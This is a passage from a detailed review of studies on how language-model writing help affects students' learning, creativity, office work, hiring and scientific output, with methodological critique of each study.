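In an early experiment, *ChatGPT-3.5 as writing assistance in students' essays*, Bašić and colleagues (2023) had nine students write essays with ChatGPT and nine without it. Both groups averaged a C. With groups this small, a difference has to reach about one standard deviation to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the gain in grades that Noy and Zhang found among professionals. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful improvement or none.

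Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of metacognitive laziness*, graded students' essays and tested their knowledge of the topic. They randomly assigned 117 university students to get help with an essay from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing-analysis tools, or to get no extra help. Essays improved most in the ChatGPT group, but these students did not learn significantly more about the topic than the others and were no better at applying that knowledge elsewhere. The title refers to students who leave metacognition, the planning and checking of their own thinking, to the model.

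"Laziness" is an interpretation, since a student who asks ChatGPT to improve an essay may be doing what the task rewards. The ChatGPT group also gained no extra knowledge, which is not the same as losing knowledge. A test of topic knowledge doesn't show how well the students would write their next essay.

The effect on the text probably depends on what students do with the model's output. *Modifying AI, Enhancing Essays* (2024) scored essays for advanced vocabulary, complex sentences and cohesion (how well the parts hold together). Essays scored higher on all three when writers actively revised the model's text, though the gain in cohesion was smaller in argumentative essays than in creative writing. The paper presents these differences as effects of revising, but the writers decided for themselves whether to revise, and skilled writers may both revise more and write better essays. Advanced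 vocabulary and complex sentences also don't always improve a text. The Dutch editors who revised business letters used simpler words and shorter clauses to make the letters easier to read.

Detailed records show that students' habits vary widely. For *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) logged every keystroke and every exchange with ChatGPT as 77 American college students wrote an essay about machines replacing human workers. The model was GPT-3.5, the default at the time. The researchers told students to treat the essay as a graded assignment and let them use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.

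The students wrote an average of 382 words in 22.5 minutes. They made an average of 4.51 requests to ChatGPT, but the median was only 2, because a few students made many requests and most made few or none. Jelson and colleagues sorted the students into four profiles by how they contributed to the essay and revised it: lead authors, collaborators, drafters and "vibe writers".

An average over students like these combines very different treatments. If ChatGPT harms learning only when it writes most of the essay, a study in which half the students make two requests or fewer could easily miss the harm. The students in *NIRVANA* also had little at stake, as their only payment was a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card. They took no writing test afterwards. Combined with the records, such a test could show whether lead authors improve more than vibe writers with similar starting skills.

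### Learning to write in English

Much of the classroom research concerns students learning English as a foreign language. Grammar and vocabulary matter more for them than in most writing courses, and ChatGPT can correct both at any time. In *Mapping research on ChatGPT and LLMs in EFL writing*, Andreou and Christani (2026) reviewed 43 studies found in a May 2025 search. AI feedback was often associated with better grammar, vocabulary and coherence, and with more engaged learners. Concerns about academic integrity and students relying too much on AI also appeared in several studies.

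The review includes quasi-experiments, which compare groups that the researchers did not form at random. In schools, these are often existing classes, because it is hard to give ChatGPT to only some students in a room. For example, a teacher might use ChatGPT with a morning class but not with an afternoon class. If the morning class improves more, the reason could be ChatGPT, keener students or a better time of day.

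Classmates also tend to resemble one another, so 60 students in two classes provide less information than 60 students chosen separately. A standard correction is:

effective number of students = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of students, m is the class size and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 60 students in classes of 30 and r at 0.1, the effective number is 60 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 15. Even that is too high for a study with one class in each group, because its data can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of being in a particular class.

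The length of the course limits the conclusions too. A few weeks of feedback may be enough for students to stop repeating a common mistake, but a study that short can't show whether they write better a year later. Better grammar in an essay that ChatGPT has corrected is also weak evidence that the student's own grammar has improved. To test that, researchers need to have the students write again without ChatGPT.

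A prominent meta-analysis that could have helped with some of these problems turned out to be unreliable. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published it in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. They estimated that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 81% of students who didn't use it.

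*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reported numerous mistakes in how Wang and Fan had taken data from the original studies. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026, and GovTech reports that the notice cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". The retraction means the paper's estimate can't be relied on, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero. The paper had recommended that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities, so anyone who quoted it to support such a policy needs other evidence.

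### Practising cover letters with AI

The best evidence that a model can improve people's own writing comes from adults recruited online. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, whose paper had the earlier title *Learning not cheating*, asked whether practising with AI helps people write a better cover letter without it. In their largest reported comparison of practice methods, with 2,003 participants, the session went as follows:

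1. Everyone spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, to measure their starting skill.
2. They took a short lesson on five principles of effective writing.
3. For practice, some rewrote a new letter alone and some rewrote it with an AI tool. Others only read a version that the AI had written, which they could not edit.
4. Everyone received one suggestion for improvement from AI, about either their own letter or the example they had read.
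5. They had seven minutes to improve another letter without AI, with a bonus for good work. The software restricted copying and pasting.

During practice, letters written with AI were 1.22 SD better than letters people wrote alone. On the unassisted test, the AI group's lead shrank to 0.34 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had practised with AI did better than about 63% of those who had practised alone.

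People who had only read the AI's letter did just as well on the test as those who had practised with AI, scoring 0.37 SD higher than those who had practised alone. One day later, the researchers invited 800 participants back, and 633 responded. The gains had hardly faded. Those who had practised with AI were 0.29 SD ahead of the solo group, and those who had read the example were 0.32 SD ahead.

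Lira and colleagues conclude that AI can teach by example. People can see in a rewritten letter which words to cut, whereas a lesson may just tell them to be concise. The comparison with practising alone supports this well, because reading the example took almost three minutes less and involved no typing.

However, people who typed less did not necessarily think less. Those who practised with AI pressed 74% fewer keys than those who practised alone, but they finished only about 40 seconds sooner. They may have spent much of the time reading.

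GPT-4o graded the letters on the five principles taught in the lesson. Its scores agreed with the average of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other (correlations of 0.70 and 0.74). Claude, another company's model, gave similar results. But if people had picked up habits that language models tend to rate highly, both models' scores might be inflated.

Human readers also compared pairs of test letters from different groups and chose the one more likely to lead to an interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 51% of their pairings, compared with 47% for letters by people who had practised alone. Some of those pairings were against the group that had read an example, so the AI group would win about 52% or 53% of direct pairings with the solo group. If readers had valued exactly what GPT-4o scored, a lead of 0.34 SD would have meant winning nearly 60%.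 Readers may have judged less consistently than GPT-4o or cared about other things. Either way, the benefit for a job applicant looks smaller than the benefit in writing scores.

The same caution applies to Lira and colleagues' experiment comparing AI with human teachers. Participants first edited a letter alone. The next day they revised it with AI, with Google Search, or with comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor, and then took the unassisted test. GPT-4o gave the AI group the highest scores. But human readers thought letters from the AI and editor groups were about equally likely to win an interview, and preferred both to letters from the Google group. The claim that AI taught people more than editors did therefore depends on the automatic scores. Matching an editor would still be impressive, since the AI costs much less.

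People don't seem to expect these results. A separate group of 150 people predicted that feedback from human editors would help more than the AI tool, and would have paid 38 cents for the feedback and 28 cents for the tool. Participants who had practised with AI or read its example learned more than those who practised alone, but did not think they had.

These experiments tested a narrow skill. In both the practice and the test, participants made short edits to a cover letter, a genre with a fairly standard form. Someone could learn that form from one good example without getting better at writing an argument or a story. Participants were mostly graduates, with an average age of 38 in the largest experiment, and over 90% were at least somewhat motivated to improve. School students with a deadline might pay less attention to the model's version.

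### Five days with ChatGPT, then none

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students for a week, with a short follow-up after a month. Each day that week, the students spent up to three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object, such as a pen, and then proposed new features for a product, such as virtual reality glasses. Thirty-one of them, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT with GPT-4 from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and seventh days and in the follow-up.

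Raters scored the ideas without knowing which group had produced them. The objects and products changed during the week, so the fair comparison is between the two groups on the same day.

| | Day 1, alone | Day 6, with or without ChatGPT | Day 7, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of object uses, ChatGPT group | 8.78 | 39.84 | 17.60 |
| Novelty of object uses, control group | 7.50 | 14.80 | 13.02 |
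| Creativity of product ideas, ChatGPT group | 4.35 | 3.76 | 3.90 |
| Creativity of product ideas, control group | 3.97 | 2.95 | 3.38 |

On the sixth day, the ChatGPT group's ideas for using objects scored more than twice as high for novelty as the control group's. Part of that lead may come from longer lists, because Liu and colleagues added up the scores of all a person's ideas. On the seventh day, the ChatGPT group scored only about a third higher than the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.053).

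Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its starting level and that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". The creativity scores don't support the second claim. On the seventh day, students who had used ChatGPT scored a little higher than the control group on most measures, as they had on the first.

According to the paper's text, none of the later differences were significant, but its detailed results mark two as significant, both in favour of the ChatGPT group. These were the usefulness of product ideas on the seventh day (p = 0.021) and the novelty of object uses after a month (p = 0.038). With 11 tests on those two days, one or two such results could be due to chance. The figures for the last day are also inconsistent. One table gives the groups' average novelty scores as 2.40 and 2.56, but another gives the difference between them as 3.69.

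The study could also have missed a real but modest gain, so its results conflict less with those of Lira and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. With about 30 people per group, a difference had to reach roughly half an SD to be significant, and the lasting gain in Lira and colleagues' experiment was only about a third of an SD.

The evidence on similarity is more worrying. On the first day, the average cosine similarity between answers was 0.35 within the group that would get ChatGPT and 0.36 within the control group. A month after the experiment, when everyone worked alone, it had risen to 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and fallen to 0.33 in the control group. Liu and colleagues report p ≤ 0.001 for this difference but, as with Doshi and Hauser's stories, the similarity scores are not independent of one another.

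If the effect is real, it may come from the same kind of learning that helped people with cover letters. Students who had seen ChatGPT's lists for five days could have picked up its usual categories of ideas and gone on using them, which would keep their ideas similar. Liu and colleagues' tasks involved short ideas, so they don't show whether students' essays would also stay more alike.

### Brain recordings of essay writers

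Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded students' brain activity as they wrote. The results attracted wide press coverage. The 54 participants came from universities around Boston. One group of 18 wrote with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with no tools. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions and wrote one essay in each, on a question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

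The researchers used *electroencephalography* (EEG), which records small changes in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. They used these recordings to calculate *connectivity*, a measure of how well activity at one electrode predicts activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools, weaker with a search engine and weakest with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.

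EEG can show differences in the groups' brain activity, which are unsurprising because the groups were doing different tasks. By the third session, according to Kosmyna and colleagues, ChatGPT users were mostly copying and pasting with little editing. A person who pastes in a paragraph will not remember composing it, and the EEG recording reflects what participants did that day without measuring how well they could write if they had to.

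Lower connectivity is also ambiguous. The paper described a fall among ChatGPT users in the third session as consistent with "neural efficiency", meaning that a familiar task takes less work, but it called lower connectivity among former ChatGPT users in the fourth session "under-engagement". Either reading could be right, and the recordings alone aren't enough to tell which.

The fourth session is the closest the study comes to an unassisted test. Eighteen people returned and swapped conditions, so former ChatGPT users wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. Nobody from the search engine group took part. Participants chose a topic they had already written about.

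Former ChatGPT users now showed more connectivity than the group without tools had in its first session, but less than that group had in its second or third. Kosmyna and colleagues attribute this gap to lasting harm from using ChatGPT, in line with the phrase "cognitive debt" in their subtitle, but a simpler explanation is that the former users had less practice. They were writing without tools in the laboratory for the first time, while the other group had done so three times, so they would be behind even if ChatGPT had done them no harm.

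Their essays also scored well with both the human teachers and an AI judge, which doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that ChatGPT users did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". But the good scores don't prove that ChatGPT taught the students anything, because they reused phrases from their earlier ChatGPT essays and may have been remembering a good answer to the same question.

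Scientists interviewed for Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, give a detailed critique:

- By their calculation, the design needed about 159 participants. (They assumed a medium-sized effect and asked for a 95% chance of detecting it. The more usual standard of 80% would require fewer, but still more than the 18 people in the fourth session.) Some analyses of individual topics had only two to four essays per group.
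- The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the paper doesn't make clear how it chose them or corrected for their number. With 1,000 tests and no correction, about 50 would be significant by chance alone.
- The count of "significant connections" shows where one group exceeded another, not how active either group's brains were. In some frequency bands, ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than the search engine group, so activity did not simply decline as people got more help.
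- The results section says that former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately in the fourth session than people who had just switched to ChatGPT. The discussion says the opposite.
- Quoting one sentence is a poor test of learning. The researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have shown more about understanding, but did not report the answers.

Stanković and colleagues also note that people with a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools, so outside help in general did not impair memory. The groups were small, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but the result fits the idea that people remember sentences better when they compose them themselves.

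The website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* calls the conclusions preliminary and acknowledges some of these criticisms, including the small sample from a few neighbouring universities and the failure to separate stages such as generating ideas and drafting. It also uses more careful wording, referring to "potential changes" where the paper has "a likely decrease in learning skills". The website does not address the criticisms of the statistical tests or the contradictory reports about quoting.

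The finding that people who let ChatGPT write an essay take in less of it remains plausible, but the study gives no good evidence that their ability to write declined.

### Good examples or skipped effort

These disagreements come from two ideas about how people learn to write. One is that they learn by seeing good writing, so a model that instantly improves their own letter helps them learn. The other is that they learn by struggling to find the argument and the words, so a model that does this for them removes the practice they need. Both can be true, and which matters more may depend on the task.

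Clearer evidence for the second view comes from a study of logic puzzles rather than writing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. The experimenters varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when it was low. Those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available, and those who put more independent effort into the puzzles improved more.

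However, people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to. The researchers try to allow for this by estimating each person's initial ability separately from later changes. A comparison based only on the randomly varied cost would be more reliable.

People also learn less from a solved puzzle than from a finished cover letter. Most of what makes a letter good is visible in the text, but a puzzle's solution doesn't show the reasoning that led to it. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and programming, and agree that AI can become a crutch when it replaces effort without giving people anything to learn from.

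Essays probably fall somewhere in between. A student can see from a model's essay how to open a paragraph or connect two points, but not how to weigh conflicting sources or notice that the first idea was wrong. That would explain how Fan and colleagues' students produced better essays without learning more about the topic.

An experiment could separate the effects of examples and effort by randomly assigning students to four groups. One would write a full draft and then read a model's version of it, one would only write, one would only read a model's version, and one would do neither. On a later unassisted test, both groups that read a model's version should do well if examples matter most, and both groups that write should do well if effort matters most. If examples and effort reinforce each other, students who do both should improve by more than the sum of the gains from writing alone and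 reading alone.

Lira and colleagues' main comparison covers part of this design. It shows that a good example can help more than a few minutes of solo practice, but no group wrote a complete letter alone before seeing the AI's version. In the editors' experiment, everyone wrote first, so there was no comparison group that skipped that step.

The test should also come later and cover more than one genre. Testing students on a lab report as well as a cover letter would help show whether they had learned to cut unnecessary words or had learned only the form of a cover letter. Lira and colleagues' participants practised with AI once, and Liu and colleagues' students used it for five days. A term-long experiment would show whether students still learn from the twentieth example and still write a draft before asking for it.

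## Evidence from ordinary work: field experiments and usage records

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and participants finished it within about an hour. At work, people decide when a model is worth using, and writing takes up only part of their week. Some researchers study this ordinary use through *field experiments*, in which they randomly offer a tool to people who then carry on with their own work. Others use records of pay, working hours or publications to compare people who chose to use the tool with people who did not.

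### Copilot in 66 firms

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran the field experiment described in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. The 66 participating firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a randomly chosen half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can summarize email threads in Outlook, draft text in Word and take notes on video meetings in Teams. For up to six months, Microsoft's software recorded when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents. The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not measure its quality. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though the results are too mixed to seem promotional.

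The table gives averages per worker. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| | Before Copilot | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.65 | −1.29* | −3.56* |
| Email threads answered a week | 13.56 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
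| Hours a week in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Hours from first edit to completion | 186.5 | −4.9 | −9.8 |
| The same, for documents with several authors | 287.9 | −41.6* | −72.8* |

The last column divides the effect of the offer by the change in use, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The offer turned roughly 36% of workers into regular users (1.29 / 3.56 ≈ 0.36), and the calculation attributes the entire saving to them. This probably overstates the effect of regular use, because the median worker with Copilot used it in 39% of weeks, not far below the cut-off, and may have saved some time too.

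People with Copilot answered about as many emails as before, so they did not save time by replying to fewer. But much of the saving may have come from reading rather than writing. They opened about seven fewer emails a week, out of 158, perhaps because they read summaries instead. The software counted email time from when someone opened a message, so it may have missed time spent reading a summary elsewhere.

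The results for documents look weaker than the 40% saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but the two studies timed different things. Noy and Zhang measured minutes of work, while the Copilot experiment measured the time from the first edit until people had made 90% of the edits, including nights, weekends and days spent waiting for a colleague. The average document took nearly eight days. If it needed three hours of work and Copilot saved 40% of that, the author would finish a little over an hour sooner, which is less than 1% of eight days and far too little for this measure to detect.

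Time spent in Word, which allows a fairer comparison, did not fall. For regular users, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 hours less a week to 0.65 hours more, which excludes a drop of much more than 10%. The number of completed documents did not clearly rise either. However, workers used Copilot less in Word than in Teams or Outlook, so a regular user of Copilot may seldom have drafted anything with it. The experiment therefore shows that giving people Copilot did little to speed up their work in Word, but not how much time it saves someone who does draft with it.

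*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, a companion report on the same experiment, found that workers with Copilot created modestly more Word documents but spent no less time in meetings. The report suggests this may be because automatic notes make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them, such as brainstorming.

Use of Copilot varied widely between workers and between firms. About 10% of workers with a licence never used it, and only 1.6% used it every week. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks in one firm to 75% in another. Workers' firms explained 26% of the variation in their use, and their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. The researchers suspect that training and management account for some of the difference between firms, but they had no data on either.

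### Danish surveys and payroll records

If chatbots save workers a lot of time, pay or working hours might eventually change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such changes in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including journalists, marketing and legal professionals, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

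Workers and their employers chose whether to adopt chatbots, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would mislead. Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = change among users − change among non-users

The estimated effect of chatbots on earnings is close to zero for users whose employers encouraged their use. These users earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out, and the gap did not grow afterwards. If pay in the two groups would have moved in parallel without chatbots, as the method assumes, the results rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Daily users, and people who said they saved over an hour a day, did no better. There was no significant effect in any single occupation, though the estimates for groups such as journalists are much less precise.

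Users in the survey also reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. The figure was 6.8% for marketing professionals whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 3.3% for legal professionals with the same encouragement, 2.8% for journalists and 1.0% for teachers. These savings were smaller than those in laboratory studies partly because people used chatbots only occasionally. The marketing professionals saved about 11% of their time on days when they used a chatbot, but they used one on only about half of their working days. (Multiplying the two gives less than 6.8% because frequent users also saved more on each day of use.) All these figures are rough because users chose from broad ranges, such as 15 to 60 minutes, and they may have overestimated their savings.

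Finding no effect on earnings is weak evidence that the time savings were not real. If someone saves 2.8% of their time and a tenth of that reaches their pay, they earn 0.28% more, which is too small to detect in a study that can only rule out effects above 2%. Recorded hours may not change either, because 85% of users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The payroll results are stronger evidence against the large, rapid changes in pay or employment that some forecasts had predicted.

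Some of the saved time may go on work that chatbots create. Among users whose employers promoted chatbots, about 17% had taken on new kinds of tasks because of them, compared with 8% of users whose employers did not. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers, for example, reported trying to detect homework written by AI. Even among teachers who had never used chatbots, 10% reported new work because of them.

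Official records did show one difference by December 2024: chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots supply some of the expertise newcomers lack, but people may also start using a chatbot because they have just changed jobs.

### More job posts but no more hires

*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment on a website where employers hire people for remote work. The experiment tracked the effects of AI drafts from the time spent writing a job post to whether anyone got the job. According to an earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024), the site randomly divided 181,962 employers who were about to post their first job in June and July 2023. One group could describe the job in a sentence or two and receive a full draft to edit, while the others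 wrote their own posts.

MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* describes employers who were offered a first draft written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. About 75% of them asked for the draft, and most of those posted it without editing. The offer cut average writing time by 44%, from about eight minutes, and made employers 19% more likely to post a job. But each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, and the total number of hires did not rise.

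The 19% rise in posts and the 15% fall in each post's chance of leading to a hire almost cancel out. If 100 posts written without AI lead to 40 hires, then with AI there would be 119 posts, each with a 34% chance of a hire (40% × 0.85), which again makes about 40 hires.

Wiles and Horton give two reasons. Some employers published posts they would not otherwise have bothered to write, though they had little intention of hiring. Employers who did want to hire put less effort into saying exactly whom they needed. In MIT Sloan's example, an employer who might have asked for four years' experience with particular programming languages instead asks for an experienced go-getter.

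The totals can't show how much each reason mattered. If the extra posts had led to no hires and the other posts had done as well as before, the average success rate would have fallen by 16% (1 − 1/1.19), which is about what happened. Some of the extra posts presumably did lead to hires, in which case other posts must have done worse. Posts from employers with the AI option were also more alike and less informative, which supports this.

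Jobseekers lost time. In the 2024 analysis, employers in the group with the AI option received 106,565 more applications but made no more hires. Even at one minute each, those extra applications would have taken nearly 1,800 hours. Employers saved about 1,600 hours, assuming that the groups were of similar size and that each of the roughly 27,000 posts in the AI group took 3.5 minutes less to write. Wiles and Horton estimate that the jobseekers' losses were six times the employers' time savings.

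Before employers could draft job posts with AI, a long, detailed post suggested that the employer was serious, because it took time to write. AI-drafted posts were all about the same length, so jobseekers lost this clue. Emma Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee for each AI draft, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, to deter those with no real interest in hiring.

Cui, Dias and Ye studied a tool for writing cover letters on a job website. Access to it made letters match job posts more closely and brought applicants more callbacks. But a close match became less informative to employers, and its correlation with callbacks fell by 51%, even though applicants used the tool for only 17% of all letters.

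Help with writing doesn't always weaken such clues. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, jobseekers with access to a non-generative writing tool had fewer errors in their résumés. Employers hired them 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and were no less satisfied with them. A corrected résumé still describes the applicant's own experience, whereas an AI drafting from one sentence has to fill the gaps with generalities. But the extra hires may have come at other applicants' expense, so total employment may not have risen.

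Faster drafting therefore helps most when writing is what delays the work. If the hospital's press officer has important news but no time to announce it, a quick draft helps her and her readers. But if every hospital uses the time saved to send twice as many releases, health reporters have more to read and no more space for stories.

### Scientists who began to use LLMs

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. After scientists began to use LLMs, their output rose relative to that of similar scientists who did not, by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

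The researchers had to infer from the text which authors used an LLM. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often words occurred in the two versions. If the wording of a later abstract was close enough to that of the rewrites, they counted the paper as LLM-assisted. They treated an author's first such paper as the start of that author's LLM use.

Counting authors as LLM users once a detector flags any of their abstracts can overstate how much LLMs raise productivity, because people who post more papers have more chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts written without an LLM. An author with two papers then has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²), while an author with ten has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

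Comparing scientists with their own earlier output controls for lasting differences between them, but not temporary ones. For example, a scientist with a new grant might start posting more papers, and the detector might flag one of them as LLM-assisted. If the grant then kept the scientist's output high, the analysis would attribute the increase to the LLM.

The detector can also make the estimated difference too small, because it misses people who heavily edit the model's text, and they may end up in the comparison group. Kusumegi and colleagues analysed only abstracts and could not tell which co-author had used the LLM. They acknowledge these problems and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The increase remained when they changed the detection method and threshold, though its size varied.

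On bioRxiv, output rose by 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that LLMs make writing easier, since people writing in a second language have more to gain from help with English. But names and workplaces are a crude guide to someone's first language, and the detector may also be less accurate on second-language writing.

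To study the quality of papers as well as their number, Kusumegi and colleagues scored how complex the writing was, based on the length of its sentences and words. They then checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

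Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. Carelessness could also explain the link between the two, since people who leave a model's elaborate sentences unedited may also do less careful research. Either way, polished writing has become a less reliable guide for editors and reviewers, as detailed job posts did for jobseekers.

The evidence on variety in science is mixed. Relative to non-users, LLM users cited 12% more books than before, as well as newer and slightly less-cited work. But *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) found that research using AI covered a narrower range of topics, even though its authors produced more papers and attracted more attention. That study covers all kinds of AI, including tools from well before ChatGPT, so its results may not apply to writing help. The two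 findings are also compatible, since scientists could cite a wider range of work while concentrating on the same topics.

### Why effects at work may be smaller or larger

Time savings look smaller at work partly because most people write for only part of the week. In the Copilot experiment, regular Word users spent 1.63 hours a week in the program. Saving 40% of that would free up 39 minutes, or less than 2% of a 40-hour week. Email offers more scope for savings because it took up nearly 12 hours a week.

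Partial uptake is the best-supported explanation. The Copilot experiment recorded both who had a licence and who used the tool, and the estimated time saving on email was nearly three times as large for regular users as for everyone with a licence. Low uptake can't explain everything, though, since even regular users spent no less time in Word.

Waiting for colleagues may also limit the gains, because one person with Copilot can't shorten a meeting alone. The researchers compared workers who had more close colleagues with Copilot with those who had fewer, and found no significant differences. The test was weak, because even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average. People finished only documents with several authors clearly faster, though these should have benefited least if waiting were the main obstacle. Perhaps Copilot helped people keep up with one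 another's edits.

Checking facts plausibly uses up some of the time saved, and the Danish survey shows that it has become a new task for some workers. But these studies did not measure how long it takes, so they can't show how much of the saving is lost. They also did not measure how much local knowledge helps. Copilot can search a company's own emails and files, which should help with a problem Noy and Zhang's participants reported, that ChatGPT knew too little about their work. To test whether this access helps, a firm would have to give some workers a version of Copilot without it.

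Effects at work could also be larger than in the laboratory, because people have months to practise. The Copilot experiment provides little evidence of this. The time saved on email appeared in the first month and persisted, but the share of workers using Copilot each week fell from a peak of 55% to about 37% in the last two months. Six months may be too short for people to reorganize their work. In Denmark, people who had adopted chatbots by late 2023 saw no clear gain in earnings a year later, but earnings are a poor measure of skill with a chatbot.

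Support from employers may help more than practice alone. Danish users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported greater time savings and better quality. Where employers combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, 28% of workers used chatbots daily, compared with 7% in workplaces with none of these. However, employers chose these policies and may have promoted chatbots where the tools were already useful.

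Humlum and Vestergaard compare the current period to the early years of computers, when firms spent heavily on reorganizing before the benefits appeared in economic statistics. They may be right, but pay would also have stayed flat so far if the technology simply has little effect on it. Longer records could help to show which explanation is correct.

Better models are another reason to expect larger effects, but these studies don't test this. Even the Danish paper of March 2026 uses records that end in December 2024. A firm could test it by randomly assigning employees a newer or older model and comparing how long they spend on the same kinds of writing.

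## Interviews and surveys of professional writers

Microsoft's records showed how often office workers used Copilot, but not why many of them didn't use it. Interviews can reveal the reasons, especially with experienced writers, who already have working habits and a style to protect. These studies are small and usually have no comparison group writing without a model, so they provide little evidence of how much a model improves a text. They are more useful for learning which parts of their work writers want help with and why they refuse it.

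### Thirteen authors and Google's Wordcraft

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Google commissioned 13 published writers to try Wordcraft, a text editor built on its language model LaMDA. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. The group included the science fiction author Ken Liu and the novelist Robin Sloan, as well as poets, game designers and comedy writers. Each had eight weeks to write a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words, kept a journal and gave two 45-minute interviews. Wordcraft could continue a story, expand on a selected phrase, rewrite a passage as instructed or chat about the draft. Google did not tell the writers how much to use it.

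The 13 stories are on the website of Google's *Wordcraft Writers Workshop*. Five of the writers treated the project as a challenge to build a story largely from generated text. Liu and two others mostly took ideas from Wordcraft and wrote the prose themselves. Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer, had Wordcraft rewrite a passage from *Frankenstein* many times. Eugenia Triantafyllou asked the chatbot about the godlike Worm-Mothers in her story, and it suggested that they swallow birds whole.

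Before they used Wordcraft, the writers most often hoped for a brainstorming partner. Afterward, many complained that they had to read dozens of suggestions to find a good one. Aaron Winslow, a game writer, did best when he followed Wordcraft's suggestions and worst when he brought his own story. The tool seems to have suited writers who didn't mind where the story went.

Nearly all the writers noticed that Wordcraft's default voice was bland. Its plots were conventional too. Yudhanjaya Wijeratne set up a fantasy town whose heroes were cartographers and builders, and Wordcraft kept turning them into warriors fighting off invaders. When Nelly Geraldine García-Rosas wrote a lesbian romance, it kept suggesting that she add a man.

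Some of the faults came more from Google's setup than from language models in general. Wordcraft gave LaMDA hidden examples of each task, and because several of them contained the name Sarah, it suggested a Sarah for every participant's story. LaMDA could also process only 1,024 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) at a time, including those examples, so it lost track of longer drafts. Later models can process far more, so a 2022 complaint about memory is weak evidence of how they perform.

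### The backlash of August 2026

Four years later, some of the participants faced public anger for taking part. According to Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* (2026), the author Lily Lachance posted a link to the study on Bluesky on 6 August and said she would never read the 13 writers again. Other users shared lists of the writers' names and threatened boycotts. Much of the anger was about technology companies training models on copyrighted books without the authors' permission.

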